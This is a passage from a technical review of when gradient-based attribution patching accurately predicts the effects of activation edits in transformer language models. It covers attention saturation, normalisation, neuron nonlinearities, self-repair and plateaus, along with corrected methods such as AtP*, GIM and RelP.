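This shows that a linear regime exists at that site, but the test is lenient. The 0.20 level is a reference line for reading the plot and wasn't derived, and an error just below it is already substantial. The plot covers only one site, two directions and their sum. Also, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez fit s to the measured responses near zero, so η_nl tests whether the response is linear but not whether the gradient predicts its slope.

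They test the gradient separately by pooling many sites, directions and strengths and plotting predicted against measured effects. They exclude strengths near zero and report that the remaining points line up with the diagonal. Individual sweeps vary more. The measured curve follows the prediction closely at one site and only partly at another. At a third, the response is so weak that its large relative error means little, and at a fourth, the curve bends well away from the prediction. These four sites were hand-picked, so they don't show how common each case is.

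Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also test realistic edits. They take the difference within each of the 20 pairs of country prompts and add it to the residual stream at the final token, with various strengths. The predictions are close to the measured effects for most pairs. The absolute error grows as the edits get stronger, but the median relative error stays small at every strength tested.

This result seems to contradict Nanda's rule, because the edit changes the whole residual stream, but the edit is made late in the network. It enters GPT-2 small after block 10, so it passes through only the last block, the final normalisation and the readout before reaching the logits. That leaves very little room for a nonlinear response. The result is therefore little evidence about early layers, where an edit has up to 11 more blocks to pass through. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez repeat the edit at other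 depths, but there they plot its measured effect, not the error of the prediction.

Most of these results appear only as plots, without a correlation or a table of errors. They are therefore hard to compare with the percentages from Zhang and Wang, and "close to the diagonal" could describe quite different levels of accuracy.

### Why the results differ so much

The type of component explains a lot. Zhang and Wang report the median error over all components and prompts for several types:

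| Component | Median error |
|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1–7.4% |
| MLP neurons, after the nonlinearity | 4.3–6.2% |
| MLP neurons, before the nonlinearity | 32.8–35.4% |
| Whole MLP layer outputs (Qwen2.5-1.5B only) | 45.6% |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4% |

This mostly agrees with Nanda's rule, although he found that the prediction usually worked for whole MLP outputs. In the rows for neurons, the prediction is far more accurate after the nonlinearity than before it, which supports Kramár and colleagues' choice to use the value after it.

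First-order predictions are also more accurate for small pieces of the residual stream than for the whole stream. Zhang and Wang used sparse autoencoders, networks that split an activation into many separate features, on two layers of GPT-2 small. For about 2,500 features per layer, predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.9996 or higher. The prediction for the whole stream is still poor, because first-order predictions add up and the feature predictions sum to the original one, apart from whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The error arises when the features change together.

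The median errors are much smaller than the errors in the earlier table. On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, the median error for heads is 4.1%, while the error for the top five heads is 68.7%. The two figures have different denominators, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a typical head barely changes between the two prompts, while heads with large effects tend to change a lot. If so, the predictions are worst for the heads that researchers most want to know about. L4H11 fits this pattern, since Zhang and Wang say underestimates are typical of heads with large displacements.

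The size of an edit only means something relative to the model, however. The median displacement of a head was 4.81 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.73 in GPT-2 small, yet the median errors were close, at 7.4% and 5.1%. Within one model, unusually large displacements do seem to hurt. In Pythia-1B, the median error was 42.6% in a run where random tokens produced very large displacements, compared with about 13% or 14% for two other kinds of edit. (That run was small, with 320 measurements.)

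The effect of the task is harder to isolate, because Zhang and Wang swap names for IOI but insert random tokens for the other two tasks. The random tokens could cause the high errors on factual prompts. One comparison in Gemma-2-2B suggests otherwise, since random tokens gave the lowest median error, at 7.4%, compared with 16.1% for activations from a different prompt and 18.3% for zero ablation.

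Depth affects prediction accuracy in the experiments on GPT-2, but a short path to the output doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error for neurons before the nonlinearity was still 33.3% for a raw logit, 38.9% for a logit difference and 40.9% for a log-probability. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the choice between these three measures seems to matter less than the choice of component.

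The choice of squared error in the robot study could matter more. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the output approaches the target, much as the gradient of the KL divergence vanishes in an unedited run. This may be one reason so many predictions for π0.5 were too small, although the same measure gave good predictions for GR00T N1.7.

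## Why and where does the linear regime end?

The exact effect of an edit is the average slope of M along the straight line from a to a + δ, multiplied by the edit. A first-order prediction uses the slope at a instead, so it is inaccurate when the slope changes along the line and the changes don't average to zero. Several parts of a transformer can change the slope.

### Saturated attention

In the earlier example, M(a) = 4σ(a), the head started at a = 0, where the curve is steepest. Suppose it starts at a = −4 instead, so that the first token gets less than 2% of its attention. The slope there is about 0.07, so the first-order prediction is that an edit of +4 will raise M by 0.28. The actual rise is 1.93, almost seven times as much.

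This is saturation, where the softmax is nearly flat at the start of the edit, so the gradient there barely reflects the steep part further along. If the edit instead starts in the steep part and ends in a flat part, the prediction is too large. From a = 0, the gradient predicts that an edit of −4 will lower M by 4, but M falls by only 1.93. The overestimates that Syed and colleagues found on Python docstrings look like this second case.

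The logistic curve from the two-token example also applies to a prompt of any length if only one key changes. Kramár and colleagues point out that the attention to the token with that key is then a logistic function of the dot product between the key and the query. The other tokens keep their relative shares of the remaining attention, so the head's output moves along a straight line as the attention weight changes. A change to the query is more complicated because it alters all the scores at once.

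Kramár and colleagues looked for saturation in Pythia-12B, using a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and a source prompt with Beijing and China instead. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were keys and queries, and patching these often changed an attention weight substantially. When Kramár and colleagues recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network, many of the errors disappeared. This is good evidence that saturation caused those errors, although it comes from one prompt pair.

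Saturation could also explain an asymmetry in edits to sparse autoencoder features. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Lindsey found that removing a feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling it did. The two edits have the same size and opposite directions, so their first-order predictions differ only in sign. If a feature has raised a from 0 to 2 on the logistic curve, removing it lowers M by 1.52 and doubling it raises M by 0.40, while the gradient predicts a change of 0.84 in each case. But we can't tell from Lindsey's result which part of the network is responsible.

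### Normalisation

Adding a vector of length c at right angles to a residual stream vector of length 1 gives a vector of length √(1 + c²), and normalisation divides by this length. The normalised vector's component along the added direction is therefore c/√(1 + c²), whereas the gradient predicts c. The component along the original direction shrinks from 1 to 1/√(1 + c²), although the gradient predicts no change.

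| c | Added direction, predicted | Added direction, actual | Original direction, predicted | Original direction, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.32 |

A steering vector's share of the normalised stream can't exceed 1, however strong the vector is. Beyond a certain strength, most of its further effect comes from reducing the share of everything else.

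An edit parallel to the stream can be even harder to predict. Multiplying the final residual stream by a positive number doesn't change the normalised vector, so the gradient in that direction is zero. Zero ablation of the final stream is an edit in exactly this direction, with δ = −h. The gradient predicts no effect, but the edit removes everything the network has computed for that token. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes almost no difference to the prediction.)

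The same problem arises when someone patches the whole stream. The base and source states usually have similar lengths but may point in quite different directions, as Nanda observed. Suppose that they have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of s, and that M is a linear function of the normalised stream. Working through the derivative gives

predicted effect = M(source) − s·M(base)

while the actual effect is M(source) − M(base). If M is −4 in the base run and +4 in the source run, and s is 0.5, the prediction is 6 and the actual effect is 8. In other words, the prediction adds all of the source's contribution but removes only half of the base's. The error comes entirely from the derivative of the length, even though the patch leaves the length unchanged. Nanda's remedy, treating the length as a constant when computing the gradient, would make this particular prediction exact.

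Normalisation may contribute to the large errors that Zhang and Wang found for the residual stream, but their measurements don't separate it from other causes. Kramár and colleagues left an empirical test of Nanda's remedy to future work.

### Neurons that switch on

GPT-2 and the Pythia models pass the input of each MLP neuron through a function called GELU, which is close to zero for large negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. A neuron with an input of −3 is effectively off. If an edit adds 4, the input becomes 1 and the neuron's output rises by 0.85. But the linear prediction is a fall of 0.05, because GELU slopes very slightly downwards at −3.

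Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input, a gate and a content value. If an edit raises the gate from 0.1 to 1 and the content from 1 to 3, the product rises from 0.1 to 3, a change of 2.9. Even with the exact changes in gate and content, the first-order prediction is only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The missing 1.8 is the product of the two changes, much like the joint effect in the M = AB example. When the gate starts near zero, the first-order prediction also gives almost no weight to a change in the content, even if the edit opens the gate.

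*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, explains why the effect of an edit can be nonlinear even though each layer only adds to the residual stream. Adding a vector at one layer changes the inputs of later layers, so what those layers add changes too, and not in proportion to the vector. The note attributes this mostly to MLPs and normalisation and less to attention, but it offers no measurements. The results of Kramár and colleagues suggest that attention matters a lot, at least for edits to keys and queries.

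### Effects that cancel

A component can affect M directly, through its own contribution to the logits, and indirectly, through later components that read its output. Suppose a patch has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the predicted total is 0.02, ten times too small, and if it overstates it by 15%, the predicted total has the wrong sign. Errors like these can occur even when both effects are only mildly nonlinear.

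In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation as a cause of false negatives. To check for it, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Attribution patching had ranked three neurons in Pythia-12B much too low, and a remedy aimed at cancellation corrected their ranks. The ratios for these three neurons were 5.35, 12.2 and 0.

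If the direct effect is 12.2 times the total and has the same sign, indirect effects must cancel about 92% of it. Overstating the indirect effects by 9% would then bring the predicted total to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect to cancel, so any cancellation must be between indirect paths. Three selected neurons can't show how common the problem is. Kramár and colleagues note that cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so averaging the absolute scores over many pairs reduces the problem.

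### Later components that compensate

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later components make up for an edit. McGrath and colleagues (2023) named self-repair the hydra effect.

The first-order prediction accounts for self-repair that starts with the smallest edit and grows in proportion to it, because the sensitivity includes the paths through the compensating components. It doesn't account for self-repair that begins only once the edit is large.

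Suppose that ablating a component would lower M by 2 if nothing else responded, and that a backup head contributes 4σ(a) to M. The ablation moves the backup head from a = −4 to a = 0, which raises its contribution by 1.93, so M falls by only 0.07. The gradient at a = −4 gives a rise of only 0.28, and therefore a predicted fall in M of 1.72. This estimate captures about 15% of the compensation and makes an edit that barely changes M look important. Measuring the edit's actual effect would quickly expose such a false positive.

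The earlier figure of about 70% compensation is for a full ablation, so we can't tell from it how much of that compensation a gradient would have predicted.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports an effect that may be related. After a vector was injected into the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the edited and unedited streams returned towards 1 over the later layers, and the component of their difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The paper concludes that the network actively reduces disturbances.

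However, a linear network could produce the same results. If every layer shrinks a disturbance by the same fraction, the disturbance decays exponentially, and the gradient fully includes this decay. Later layers could also make the two streams more similar by adding nearly the same vectors to both. To find out whether the recovery is nonlinear, one would have to inject vectors of different sizes and check whether the remaining disturbance stays proportional to the size of the injected vector.

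### Is the curvature local or downstream?

Some of these problems arise at the edited component and others later in the network. A correction can use the shape of the component's own function if most of the curvature is local, but it needs information about the rest of the network if most of the curvature is downstream.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the curvature arises downstream of the edited neuron. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the neuron's own function, f″(z), with the second derivative of M with respect to the neuron's input z. Across three model families, the two differed by factors of 2 to 66, and their correlation was 0.04. Adding ½f″(z)δ² to correct the predictions gave errors above 750%, much worse than with no correction.

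To see what this comparison involves, write M = G(f(z)), where G is everything after the neuron. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = G′·f″(z) + G″·f′(z)²

The first term is the curvature of the neuron's own function, f″(z), multiplied by G′, the sensitivity of M to the neuron's output. The second term comes from curvature downstream. A fix based only on the neuron's own function omits the second term, and one that uses f″(z) alone, as this one did, also omits the factor G′ from the first.

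Leaving out G′ can do enormous damage by itself. Take a GELU neuron at z = 0, an edit of 1, and a linear downstream network with G′ = 0.05. The actual effect is 0.042:

| Prediction | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.025 | 41% |
| With ½f″(z)δ² added | 0.424 | about 900% |
| With ½G′f″(z)δ² added | 0.045 | 7% |

The unscaled correction fails badly in this example even though there is no downstream curvature. The low correlation could have the same explanation. G′ varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so f″(z) could be a poor guide to the curvature of M even if the downstream network were linear.

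It is also unclear which of the two second derivatives is larger. In one passage, Zhang and Wang write that the network's curvature is 2 to 66 times the local curvature. If so, the local correction would be at most half the size of the second-order term it is supposed to supply. Ignoring higher-order terms, adding it could increase the error by no more than half, even with the wrong sign. An error above 750% suggests instead that f″(z) was often much too large.

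Other measurements by Zhang and Wang suggest that the main source of error for MLP neurons is the neuron's own nonlinearity. Predictions were far more accurate for edits made after the nonlinearity than for edits made before it, although the downstream network is the same in both cases. Kramár and colleagues improved predictions for keys and queries by recomputing the softmax, which suggests that the softmax is also a major source of error there.

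By contrast, a local fix has no nonlinearity to correct when the edit is to an attention head's output. The model multiplies that output by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, so all the curvature must come from later in the network. This applies to L4H11, the GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked too low, and to edits of the residual stream. Zhang and Wang are therefore right that local fixes are incomplete, but their comparison with f″(z) is not good evidence for this.

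### Flat regions with sharp edges

The response of the network as a whole can also saturate. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the final-token residual streams of two prompts after the first layer. They moved the activation from one to the other along a straight line, using 50 evenly spaced points, and measured how far the final layer's output moved.

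Janiak and colleagues first tried a few hand-picked pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, moving the activation gradually from one prompt's to the other's. For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They call the flat parts stable regions, while other researchers call them activation plateaus.

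They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, although they contain the same softmax, normalisation and MLP functions. The architecture therefore allows plateaus, but they develop during training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

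In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of the line, but the output seemed to jump only once. Most of these sign changes evidently had little effect individually, so counting the neurons that an edit switches on or off may be a poor way to judge whether the edit's effect will be linear.

In the running example, moving a from −4 to +4 raises M by 3.86. Both ends lie on plateaus with the same slope, which predicts a rise of only 0.57, while the slope at the midpoint predicts a rise of 8. In real networks, the base and source gradients may also agree because both come from flat regions, so their agreement doesn't prove that the response is linear. The midpoint gradient worked well for the earlier edit from 0 to 3, but it can be far off if the midpoint lies on a sharp edge.

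Attribution patching gives good results despite plateaus, possibly for two reasons. First, researchers usually patch between similar prompts, such as two that differ in one name. Janiak and colleagues found a nearly linear response for such pairs, though they showed only three, and the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Second, patching one head usually moves the residual stream much less than replacing all of it, so many single-head patches may stay on the plateau, where the predicted and measured effects are both small. Several of these patches together could still cross the plateau's edge, and adding up their predicted effects would miss the jump.

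One theory explains plateaus as error correction. Language models are thought to represent more features than their activations have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap makes each active feature interfere slightly with others. A network that computes with such features would have to suppress this interference while letting real features through, so it should respond more to feature directions than to arbitrary ones.

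Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in six models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle needed to move the stream in the second-to-last layer by a set amount. The chosen directions were associated with concepts such as wealth and gender, or were mixtures of two such directions.

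If a network responds linearly, the edits that produce a given amount of movement form an ellipse in the plane of two edit directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted a more general curve with an adjustable exponent, where 2 gives an ellipse and a higher value means that mixtures need a larger edit than pure directions. The exponent was about 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts, and about 2 for random directions and for the main directions of variation in the activations. This fits the theory, but with two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture needs an edit only about 5% larger than either direction alone.

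(One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B, so at least one Gemma model does have plateaus. The exception that Janiak and colleagues noted may reflect their different kind of edit or a different version of Gemma.)

If the theory is right, tests with random directions could be misleading. The directions that researchers want to patch or steer are more likely than random ones to correspond to features, so a smaller edit along them is more likely to leave a plateau.

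### Conditions that favour a linear response

First-order predictions should work best under four conditions, but the evidence for them is uneven:

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit relative to the stream | Mostly inferred | The normalisation formula; sweeps in GPT-2 show larger absolute errors for stronger edits |
| Late layers | Measured, with exceptions | Clear trend in GPT-2, but not in Gemma-2-2B |
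| Unsaturated attention | Measured in one setting | Keys and queries in Pythia-12B on one prompt pair |
| Logits instead of probabilities | Mostly inferred | The shape of the softmax; measured differences are small and uncertain |

The linear prediction holds only if attention is unsaturated both before and after the edit. In the example, attention starts as far from saturation as possible, at a = 0, but the prediction for an edit of −4 is still twice the actual effect.

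The evidence on depth is mixed. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature of M changes as a patch moves a head's output. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but Gemma-2-2B showed no clear trend. These estimates measure changes in curvature, so they are only indirect evidence about first-order errors. In Pythia-410M on the name-completion task, the second-order term was largest relative to the prediction in layers 11 to 15 of 24, where the heads that perform the task are concentrated. A component's role may therefore matter as much as its depth. For plateaus, Janiak and colleagues found that the jump was smoother, but still present, when they edited Qwen2-1.5B after layer 7 instead of layer 1.

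After the last block, only the final normalisation and the readout remain. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that in Llama-3.2-3B, on a task with two possible answers, the gradients at this stage pointed in almost the same direction for all prompt pairs, as one would expect from a nearly linear readout. Gemma-2 models also cap their logits, which adds another function that can saturate.

The same logistic curve is the reason to use logits rather than probabilities. If we consider only "Paris" and "Madrid", the probability of "Paris" is σ(M), where M is their logit difference. Suppose M starts at −4 and an edit raises it by 4. Even if M responds perfectly linearly, the first-order estimate of the rise in probability is 0.07, while the actual rise is 0.48.

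Zhang and Wang's comparison of output measures doesn't really test this. Their errors for probability and log-probability were almost identical. They attribute this to the edits being small enough that both measures were nearly linear in the logit. The choice between logits and probabilities should matter most for edits large enough to change the model's answer.

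## Can a changed backward pass repair the prediction?

A backward pass applies one rule for each operation in the network. In ordinary backpropagation the rule is the derivative, but researchers can substitute another one. Several methods do this at the operations that cause prediction errors, mainly the softmax, normalisation and gated neurons, and keep the rest of attribution patching unchanged. Most take little more computation than attribution patching. Some of the new rules improve predictions for single edits, while others help find circuits but make those predictions worse.

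### Recomputing the attention weights

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues combined two changes in a method they call AtP\*. One is the exact softmax step that removed many of the underestimates for keys and queries in Pythia-12B. For a query, it works like this:

1. Save the query from the source run, and the keys and attention weights from the base run.
2. Combine the source query with the base keys and apply the softmax. This gives the attention weights that the patch would produce.
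3. Subtract the base weights and multiply the difference by the gradient of M with respect to the attention weights.

Take the earlier example, M(a) = 4σ(a), with an edit that moves the score difference a from −4 to 0. The attention weight rises from 0.018 to 0.5, and the gradient of M with respect to that weight is 4, so the prediction is 1.93. This is exactly right, whereas the ordinary gradient predicts 0.28. (It is exact only because everything after the softmax is linear in this example.)

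Keys take more work, because patching one key changes how much attention its token receives from every later position. For a prompt of T tokens, recomputing all the weights for each key takes a number of operations proportional to T³. But each patch changes only one score per query, and the other tokens' weights stay in the same proportions, so they can all be calculated from the new weight on the patched token. Kramár and colleagues use this to make the number of operations proportional to T². The corrections for all keys and queries together take less computation than two forward passes.

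The correction helps only with edits that feed directly into a softmax. An edit to a head's output may also change attention in later layers, but AtP\* still uses the ordinary gradient for those changes.

### Dropping one layer at a time

The second change, GradDrop, deals with effects that cancel. For each layer in turn, it sets to zero the gradient that passes through that layer's additions to the residual stream, then computes every component's score from the remaining gradient. A component's final score is the average of the absolute values of these scores, multiplied by L/(L − 1) for a model with L layers. This factor corrects for the score that is always zero because the component's own layer was dropped.

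In the earlier example, a patch had a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, and a 10% error in the indirect effect reduced the predicted total from 0.2 to 0.02. If the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect goes through one of them, dropping that layer gives a score of 2, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.02. The final score is (2 + 10 × 0.02)/11 = 0.2, so the component is no longer near the bottom of the list. The score matches the true effect only by coincidence, since in a model with 24 layers it would be 0.11.

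GradDrop scores are useful for screening, but they don't predict an edit's effect. They have no sign, and a component whose direct and indirect effects really cancel still gets a positive score. Computing them also takes L extra backward passes, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. In GPT-2 small this is equivalent to 13 to 24 forward passes, compared with about four for attribution patching.

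Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, scoring each method by how many forward passes it needed to find the most important components. Plain attribution patching did much better than methods without gradients, such as patching components in blocks and then searching the blocks with large effects. AtP\* improved on plain attribution patching, but still ranked a small minority of important components far too low.

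They recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. When averaging over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. Averaging already reduces cancellation, so GradDrop adds less there.

These tests measure rankings, so they don't show whether the predicted sizes improved. Zhang and Wang report that AtP\* lowered the error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, but this is weak evidence about the original method. They had to reimplement it, and they describe GradDrop differently, as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region changes under perturbation". They also edited head outputs, which the original softmax correction doesn't affect.

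### A bound on what the ranking missed

A better ranking can still miss an important component, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical check. They set aside the components with the highest scores (1,024 in their example) and patch random subsets of the rest, many at a time. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects add, the difference estimates the component's own effect.

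A t-test then gives an upper limit on the size of each component's effect, and the largest of these limits applies to all of them. We can then say, for example, with 99% confidence that no remaining component has an effect above θ. Using more subsets tightens the limit. For an average over many prompt pairs, each run can use a different pair, so the check takes much less compute than confirming 1,024 components on every pair.

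The check relies on effects being roughly additive. In the example M = AB, where both components start at 0, patching A alone has no effect. But if each subset includes B with probability p, the estimated effect of A is p. If components interact only in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with the others. These interactions can have either sign, so they could also offset a real effect and make the bound too low.

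### A backward pass for joint edits

AtP\* is still meant to identify the components that matter when patched alone. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, argue that this is often the wrong target. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector. If an edit lowers one token's score, the softmax moves attention to the other token, and the head's output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The output changes much only if both scores fall.

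The ordinary gradient is nearly zero in this situation. Write s_k for the attention weight on token k and g_k for the gradient of M with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the score of token j is then

∂M/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

If the tokens that receive substantial attention all have the same g, every term in the sum is small, because either the difference is zero or the weight s_k is tiny.

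Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules in the backward pass:

- At the softmax, it divides the scores by a temperature above 1 and uses the gradient of the resulting, flatter distribution.
- At normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant.
- Where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient. This applies to queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two parts of a gated neuron.

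An example shows what the softmax rule does. A head has scores of 4, 4 and 0 for three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, and M is its output. The edits lower one or both of the high scores to 0. For the last row, we use the formula above with attention weights computed at a temperature of 2.

| | Fall in M, one score lowered | Fall in M, both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.009 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.018 | 0.04 |
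| Gradient at temperature 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The higher temperature brings the prediction for the joint edit much closer to the actual effect, but it makes the prediction for the single edit about 14 times too large. Both predictions use the same gradient, so no temperature can make both accurate. Edin and colleagues say they developed the rule empirically, by looking for techniques that best approximated joint ablation and gave faithful explanations.

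The halving rule involves a similar trade-off. Edin and colleagues give an example in which the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so their product is 20X². Changing X from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts 360, and halving it gives the right answer. However, changing X from 3 to 2 lowers the product by 100, while the gradient predicts 120 and half the gradient predicts 60. For a very small edit, the gradient's prediction is almost exact, so halving it gives about half the true effect. The rule therefore suits edits that set an input to zero, but the source activation in a patch is rarely zero.

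### Better circuits, worse predictions for single heads

Edin and colleagues report that GIM gave the best results so far on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They combined GIM with edge attribution patching, replacing only the backward pass. They tested it on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Freezing the normalisation divisor and halving gradients gave much larger gains together than either did alone.

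By contrast, Zhang and Wang found that GIM predicted the effects of individual heads worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error for the five most important heads rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. On factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 60.8% to 89.5%. Predicting zero for every head would normally give an error of at most 100%. The only improvement was on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where the error fell from 44.1% to 41.4%.

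These results are compatible because the two tests use different edits. The benchmark evaluates a circuit by replacing all activations outside it at once, so a good method has to identify redundant components that matter together. Zhang and Wang patch one head at a time, and patching a redundant head alone has little effect. GIM gives such a head a high score, which helps on the benchmark but counts as an error in Zhang and Wang's test. They agree that their result "does not invalidate GIM for its intended use case".

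The difference goes beyond scale, because GIM also found fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, its five highest-scoring heads included 24% of the five with the largest measured effects, compared with 46% for attribution patching. The ordinary gradient is therefore the better choice for shortlisting heads for single-head patching.

However, in one of Zhang and Wang's own comparisons, on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. The 4.4% figure is close to the median they report for all heads, so this comparison probably reflects typical heads, most of which have small effects. GIM may reduce the error for those heads but increase it for the few with large effects. It's also unclear how much of GIM they tested, since they mention only the softmax change when describing their implementation.

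### Relevance patching

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) go further and replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method divides a network's output score among the inputs of each layer in turn, using rules meant to preserve the total. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the displacement by these coefficients, where attribution patching uses the gradient. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

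GIM and RelP share some rules but treat attention very differently:

| Operation | GIM | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Gradient at a higher temperature | Attention weights held constant |
| Normalisation | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Ordinary derivative | Input times a constant |
| Gated neurons | Gradient halved | Gradient halved |

(GELU and SiLU both multiply their input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP holds this factor at its base value.)

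Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. RelP correlated more strongly with activation patching across these models, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

The GPT-2 Large figure is a correlation, which can depend heavily on a few large values. Nanda found that predictions were much worse for the first MLP in GPT-2 small than for the others. If the same holds in GPT-2 Large, one layer could account for much of the gradient's failure. The correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size, and all of these comparisons use a single task.

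RelP could do better on large edits for at least two reasons, even though its coefficients aren't derivatives. It holds the normalisation divisor constant, which is Nanda's remedy for patches of the whole residual stream. It also holds attention constant, which can limit the error from a steep gradient. For example, if an edit moves a from 0 to 12 in M(a) = 4σ(a), M rises by 2. The gradient predicts a rise of 12, while RelP predicts no change, which is wrong but much closer.

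However, RelP holds attention weights constant, so it predicts zero effect for every edit to a query or a key. It also misses the effect of any component that works by changing where a later head attends. Edin and colleagues object to constant attention weights for this reason. The softmax correction in AtP\* is designed to predict these effects.

The rules for neurons don't solve the earlier problems with large edits either. In the GELU example, an edit of +4 switched the neuron on and raised its output by 0.85. RelP multiplies the edit by the neuron's base factor of 0.0014 and predicts a rise of only 0.005. In the gated neuron example, the output rose by 2.9 and the gradient predicted 1.1. Halving the gradient lowers the prediction to 0.55.

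### Reconstructing an output is not predicting a change

SiLU, f(x) = xσ(x), gives a simple example of what freezing does. At x = 2, its output is 1.762. If we freeze σ(x) at its value there, 0.881, we get the linear function 0.881x, which reproduces the output at x = 2 exactly.

Now move x from 2 to 2.5:

| | Slope | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | – | 0.549 |
| Gradient | 1.091 | 0.545 |
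| Frozen | 0.881 | 0.440 |

The gradient is better because it includes both terms from the product rule, σ(x) + xσ′(x), while freezing keeps only the first. As the edit shrinks, the gradient's relative error falls to zero, but the frozen prediction remains about 19% too low. The frozen slope therefore has a linear regime at this point only if we accept an error of that size.

For zero ablation, however, the frozen slope is more accurate than the gradient. Changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.762, which the frozen slope predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts a drop of 2.182. The frozen slope is the average slope between zero and the current input, so multiplying it by the input gives the amount of output lost when the input is set to zero.

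In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden applies the same idea to whole networks. In many recent models, one can write each operation as A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Golden holds every A(x) at its value for one prompt and computes the Jacobian of the frozen network, which consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the model's final vector, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The same calculation with the ordinary Jacobian gives a vector far from the correct one.

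Golden shows this for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The method takes about ten seconds for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B. It requires linear layers without biases, because a matrix times the input would not include the constant that a bias adds.

An error of 10⁻¹³ shows that the frozen calculation is correct, but it is almost no evidence of how the output would respond to a change. In Llama 3.2 3B, the final vector has 3,072 entries, while the eight matrices for an eight-token prompt have about 75 million in total, so a vast number of other matrices would give the same vector. Golden states that the reconstruction is accurate only at the original input, not near it, and that each new prompt needs its own matrices.

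The matrices can still help describe what happened on a particular prompt. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions accounted for most of each matrix. Some of the input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some of the output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Finding out what would happen if the prompt mentioned a different place requires running the model again or using the model's actual derivatives.

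(The exact result for zero ablation doesn't carry over to removing one token from a prompt. In the frozen network, the loss is that token's matrix times its embedding. In the real network, the other tokens would also receive more attention.)

### Following paths with attention frozen

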